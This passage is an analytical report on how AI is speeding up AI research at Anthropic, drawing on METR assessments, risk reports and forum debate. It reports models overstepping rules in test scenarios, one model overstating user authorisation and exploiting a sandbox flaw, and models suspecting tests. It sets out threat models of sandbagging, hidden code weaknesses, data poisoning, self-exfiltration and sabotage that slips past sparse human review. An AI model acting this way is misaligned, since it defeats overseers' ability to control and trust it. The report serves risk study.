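However, Mythos 5.2 was also unusually likely to suspect a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Help Net Security does not report how often this happened. For suspicion alone to explain the drop from Mythos 5's 39% rate of overstepping to 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 would have had to suspect a test in about 92% of the scenarios, assuming it never overstepped in those and behaved exactly like Mythos 5 in the rest. Opus 5.5 had nearly the same low rate and was less likely to suspect a test. The improvement is therefore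 probably at least partly real, although nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the comparison.

Even a 3.1% rate matters when a company runs many agents. If 10,000 agents faced scenarios like these, about 310 would overstep. This calculation also assumes that each agent acts alone. On OpenAI's message board, a few agents drew in hundreds of others, an effect that testing one agent at a time would miss.

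In everyday work the rates are much lower, because most tasks give a model no reason to break a rule. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored inside the company, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. The model did this to finish the user's task, not to pursue an aim of its own. An outside tester also saw it use a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity.

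### Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk

Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings separately from the risk that AI will automate research. It raised its misalignment rating from very low to low between February and August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low in August, judging that its models had not reached the threshold for extra safeguards. AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, Webull reports. On that evidence, the models were still well short of replacing its human researchers. Anthropic was less confident of this judgement than before because its models had begun to reach the top of the most concrete tests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026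 Risk Report* (2026) treats the rating as unchanged since February, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the February rating as very low and finds that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk before its models could do its researchers' jobs. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covers Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered this its best-aligned model so far, but judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The update explains that the model was more capable than its predecessors, that people used it with less supervision, and that its skill with software made it better at getting round restrictions. The model was less inclined to misbehave, but this was outweighed by its greater opportunity to do so and its better chance of succeeding.

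Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring and security, which it thought tolerable for a model of that ability but not for much more capable ones. Filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons were later found not to have run on millions of contractors' conversations over eleven months. Anthropic had not noticed, which gives some support to its worry about more capable models.

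To estimate the risk, Anthropic asks whether a model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. On the first question, it argued in April that Mythos Preview had no dangerous, consistent aims of its own. It reasoned that earlier models could not have reliably hidden such aims across so much use, and none had shown signs of them. Anthropic admits that this argument is weaker for Mythos Preview because the gap in ability between it and the previous model was unusually large.

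On the second question, the company considers six routes to harm. A model could do safety research badly on purpose, either in general or on particular projects. It could hide weaknesses in code for later models to use, or corrupt the data that trains them. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. These routes depend on skill with software, access to important systems and the ability to keep a secret, and none obviously requires a scientific discovery.

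Research ability still matters in Anthropic's account, but mainly because it leads to models being trusted more. The company thinks a very large impact is at least plausible once models are about as capable as its research scientists, because it would probably then let them do major technical work with very little oversight.

Anthropic's main concern is also an indirect harm. It worries that a current model could make a later, more powerful model much more likely to cause a catastrophe, for example by raising the chance by half. This could happen even if causing human extinction requires new ideas, because a model with no original ideas could sabotage the work meant to keep its successor safe, and the successor might have such ideas.

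## Measurements of AI doing AI research

A model with no original ideas could help produce a successor that had them just by doing its job well, without sabotaging anything. Much of AI development consists of writing code, running experiments and recombining known methods. If AI systems take over that work, progress could speed up without anyone having a deep insight.

### Lego or general relativity

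In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says he thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego, and less like discovering general relativity. Developers take a system that works, make part of it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and start again. They also spend a lot of time rerunning experiments with different settings. Ideas as important as the transformer come along only occasionally. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks it may not need to. He puts the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

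His evidence is mostly public test results. In one benchmark, CORE-Bench, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic also has its models speed up the training code for a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would probably need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, though that doesn't show how much faster the same person could make it in a month.

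Models did less well at giving small language models further training. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, while versions that professional researchers trained scored 51%.

All these tasks apply known methods and have a clear score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes reproducing results as a prerequisite for original research, which is different from doing it. Clark accepts this distinction. He thinks AI can automate much or all of AI engineering, but that nobody yet knows how much of AI research it can automate. He expects an uncreative system to improve itself more slowly than a creative one. He also thinks nothing more impressive has replaced "Move 37", a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, and he sees this as weak evidence against AI creativity. He wrote this before the autumn's mathematical results.

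### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading still means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude led a quarter of the projects but people would have finished them just as quickly, progress would not have sped up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But people probably hand over the easiest work first, so the remaining three-quarters may take longer to hand over.

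OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. That figure leaves out the failures, so the agents must have finished fewer than half of all such tasks without help. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, as described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

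The amount of code a company produces is easier to count. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and only Claude checked his mathematics.

To illustrate the argument, suppose that research output is C^a × R^(1−a), where C is code, R is everything else and a is the weight on code. If C and R have equal weight and R stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If the weight on code is only one-third, output doubles. But if AI also writes twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code only quadruples, and the two multipliers fall to 2 and about 1.6. Kwa assumes that the code is as good and as concise as it was before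 2025.

Faster coding also shifts the delay to other parts of a project. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review is now the bottleneck inside Anthropic. If writing and reviewing code each take half of a project's time, a model that writes code instantly only doubles the project's speed.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR has also timed open-source developers working with and without AI. In early 2025, their tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later study that METR reported in February 2026, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect.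 METR thinks the true benefit could be much larger, because some of the developers and tasks that would have gained most from AI never entered the experiment.

### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October a small METR team examined Anthropic's data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR does not accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

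METR relied partly on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

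The result depends a good deal on the method.

| Estimate of Anthropic's pace | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
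| Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 | 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and partly because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow start would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration, which might help to explain why the estimate is lower when other developers' models are included. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because AI could soon automate more of the research. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

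Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check. His full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

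McCandlish also reports METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The company's pace therefore seems to have roughly doubled while people still made the most important contributions. This is good evidence for Clark's argument that a system can greatly speed up AI development without much originality, but weaker evidence that such a system could keep development going by itself.

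### A threshold at two

Anthropic's safety policy includes a capability threshold for automated research, which is met if AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one that this threshold had not yet been met. The private version's central estimate was an acceleration of just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

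In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had objected more broadly to the company's February report, finding that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

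Anthropic's 9 November system card for Mythos 5.2 put the model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Mowshowitz objected that the company's own figures did not support any confidence in that judgement. Anthropic estimated the pace at 1.88 times the earlier rate, and when it refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more.

His objection is reasonable, but it assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of it, as METR tentatively estimates, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI alone accounted for a doubling, because 80% of the extra 1.25 is 1. That is near the top of Anthropic's interval. But METR thinks AI's share is growing, so an estimate based on the past year may already be too low.

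The next day Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold after all. The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and the declaration rests on what the company expects from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the declaration is compatible with the system card, because the card assesses only one model. The measured acceleration had hardly changed, and the danger does not change suddenly at the threshold of 2. Whether the acceleration will continue matters more for the question of originality.

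### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A system that speeds up AI research does not necessarily cause runaway progress. Suppose AI capability takes 12 months to double, and each further doubling requires twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast, the next two take 16 and then about 21 months, so progress slows. If each makes research twice as fast, every doubling takes 12 months. If each makes research three times as fast, the next two take eight and then about five months, so progress accelerates.

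Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, uses an equation that matches the middle case. If C is the ability of AI systems to do AI research, and progress is proportional to that ability, then

dC/dt = kC,

and C grows exponentially with a constant doubling time. Lermen assumes that AI overcomes limits such as slow experiments, scarce data and hardware, and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

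Hardware growth already accounts for a large part of AI progress. Lermen cites estimates that the computing power available for AI doubles every seven months, and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months. Together they double "effective compute" every 1/(1/7 + 1/8) months, or about 3.7. If AI research doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement but didn't change hardware growth, the doubling time would fall to about 2.5 months, so effective compute would grow only about 1.5 times as fast. For effective compute to grow twice as fast, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast.

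METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. It also says existing evidence is too thin to forecast how automated research will develop.

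People still set priorities, review code and make the contributions to training that AI cannot, and they don't work twice as fast each time the models improve. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate research at Anthropic. But the model reportedly solved a clear majority of an internal set of tasks that each represented about a month of unpublished academic work. As AI takes over more of the work people do now, AI development comes closer to sustaining itself.

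### Whether small gains add up

The sceptics on the alignment forums could accept all these measurements and still expect that automated research will only bring developers to the end point of current methods sooner. METR's estimate does not refute them, because it covers well-specified tasks, where they predict the largest gains. METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader tasks.

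Their critics think that many small gains could produce a broader ability. For example, to learn on the job in a basic way, a model needs only frequent retraining on well-chosen examples from its own work, and AI is learning to do this kind of engineering. Such a model would probably be better at long projects, even if no step in its development involved a new concept. The sceptics reply that this retraining would not teach it entirely new skills.

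The two sides also disagree about what has driven progress so far. The sceptics think better algorithms have contributed little, but by the estimates Lermen cites, algorithms have contributed nearly as much as hardware. METR found that compute growth did not cause the recent acceleration, so something else about the research improved. This counts somewhat against the sceptics, though the improvement might have come from better practice tasks for training, which would fit their account. Anthropic redacted the details that might show where the improvement came from.

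One participant in the forum discussion proposed a test of whether models can learn in the way the sceptics think they can't. A developer would remove everything about a deep subject, such as general relativity, from a model's training data, then give the model one textbook on it and assign research that a competent graduate student could do. If each new generation of models did better, the gains from automated research would be spreading beyond the tasks that developers train for. If scores stayed flat while benchmark results rose sharply, the sceptics' position would be much stronger. The test would be expensive because it requires training a large model from scratch.

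Automated research might also come across an important idea by running more experiments. If one experiment in 100,000 revealed a much better way to build AI, a laboratory running 10,000 a year would wait about ten years for it on average, and one running 100,000 would wait about a year. These numbers are invented, and the second laboratory would need far more computing power unless each of its experiments used less. A person or an AI system would also have to recognise that the result mattered. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at changing direction when the evidence called for it, so they might have missed such a result.

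### More research than anyone can read

Faster research becomes an alignment risk if people lose track of what the systems are doing. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each writing about 1,000 tokens a second, would produce roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could get through about 100 million words a day, or around one ten-thousandth of the output.

Managers of large companies don't read everything their staff write either. Spot checks are good at catching common faults but bad at catching a rare act of sabotage. If an agent hid one harmful change in that output, readers who chose what to read at random would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it. AI monitors could read the rest, but people would then have to trust the monitors.

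Small errors in alignment could also build up from one generation to the next. Clark imagines a technique that is 99.9% accurate each time a system builds its successor. If nobody repairs the errors, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. Anthropic also warns that rare cases of misalignment could compound until people lose control of the systems, The Decoder reported.

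The same ability can also help people find and repair errors. In one Anthropic experiment that Clark describes, a researcher gave a team of AI agents a direction for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. The agents then worked on their own and found techniques that beat a baseline designed by Anthropic's staff. The experiment was small and covered only one scored problem, and the techniques had not yet carried over to a production model. Because a person chose the problem, the experiment did not compare agents with people at choosing what to study.

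Lermen expects automation to help capability research more than alignment research, because developers can measure a program's speed or check a proof, but have no good measure of honesty. Some parts of alignment do have benchmarks, but models sometimes recognise them as tests. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal processing during tests and found signs that the model suspected a test in 29% of transcripts, though it mentioned this in only about 1%. Automated researchers trying to raise a safety score could therefore produce a model that is only better at recognising the test. To detect this, a human supervisor would need evidence from outside the benchmark, such as the model's internal processing or its behaviour in ordinary use.
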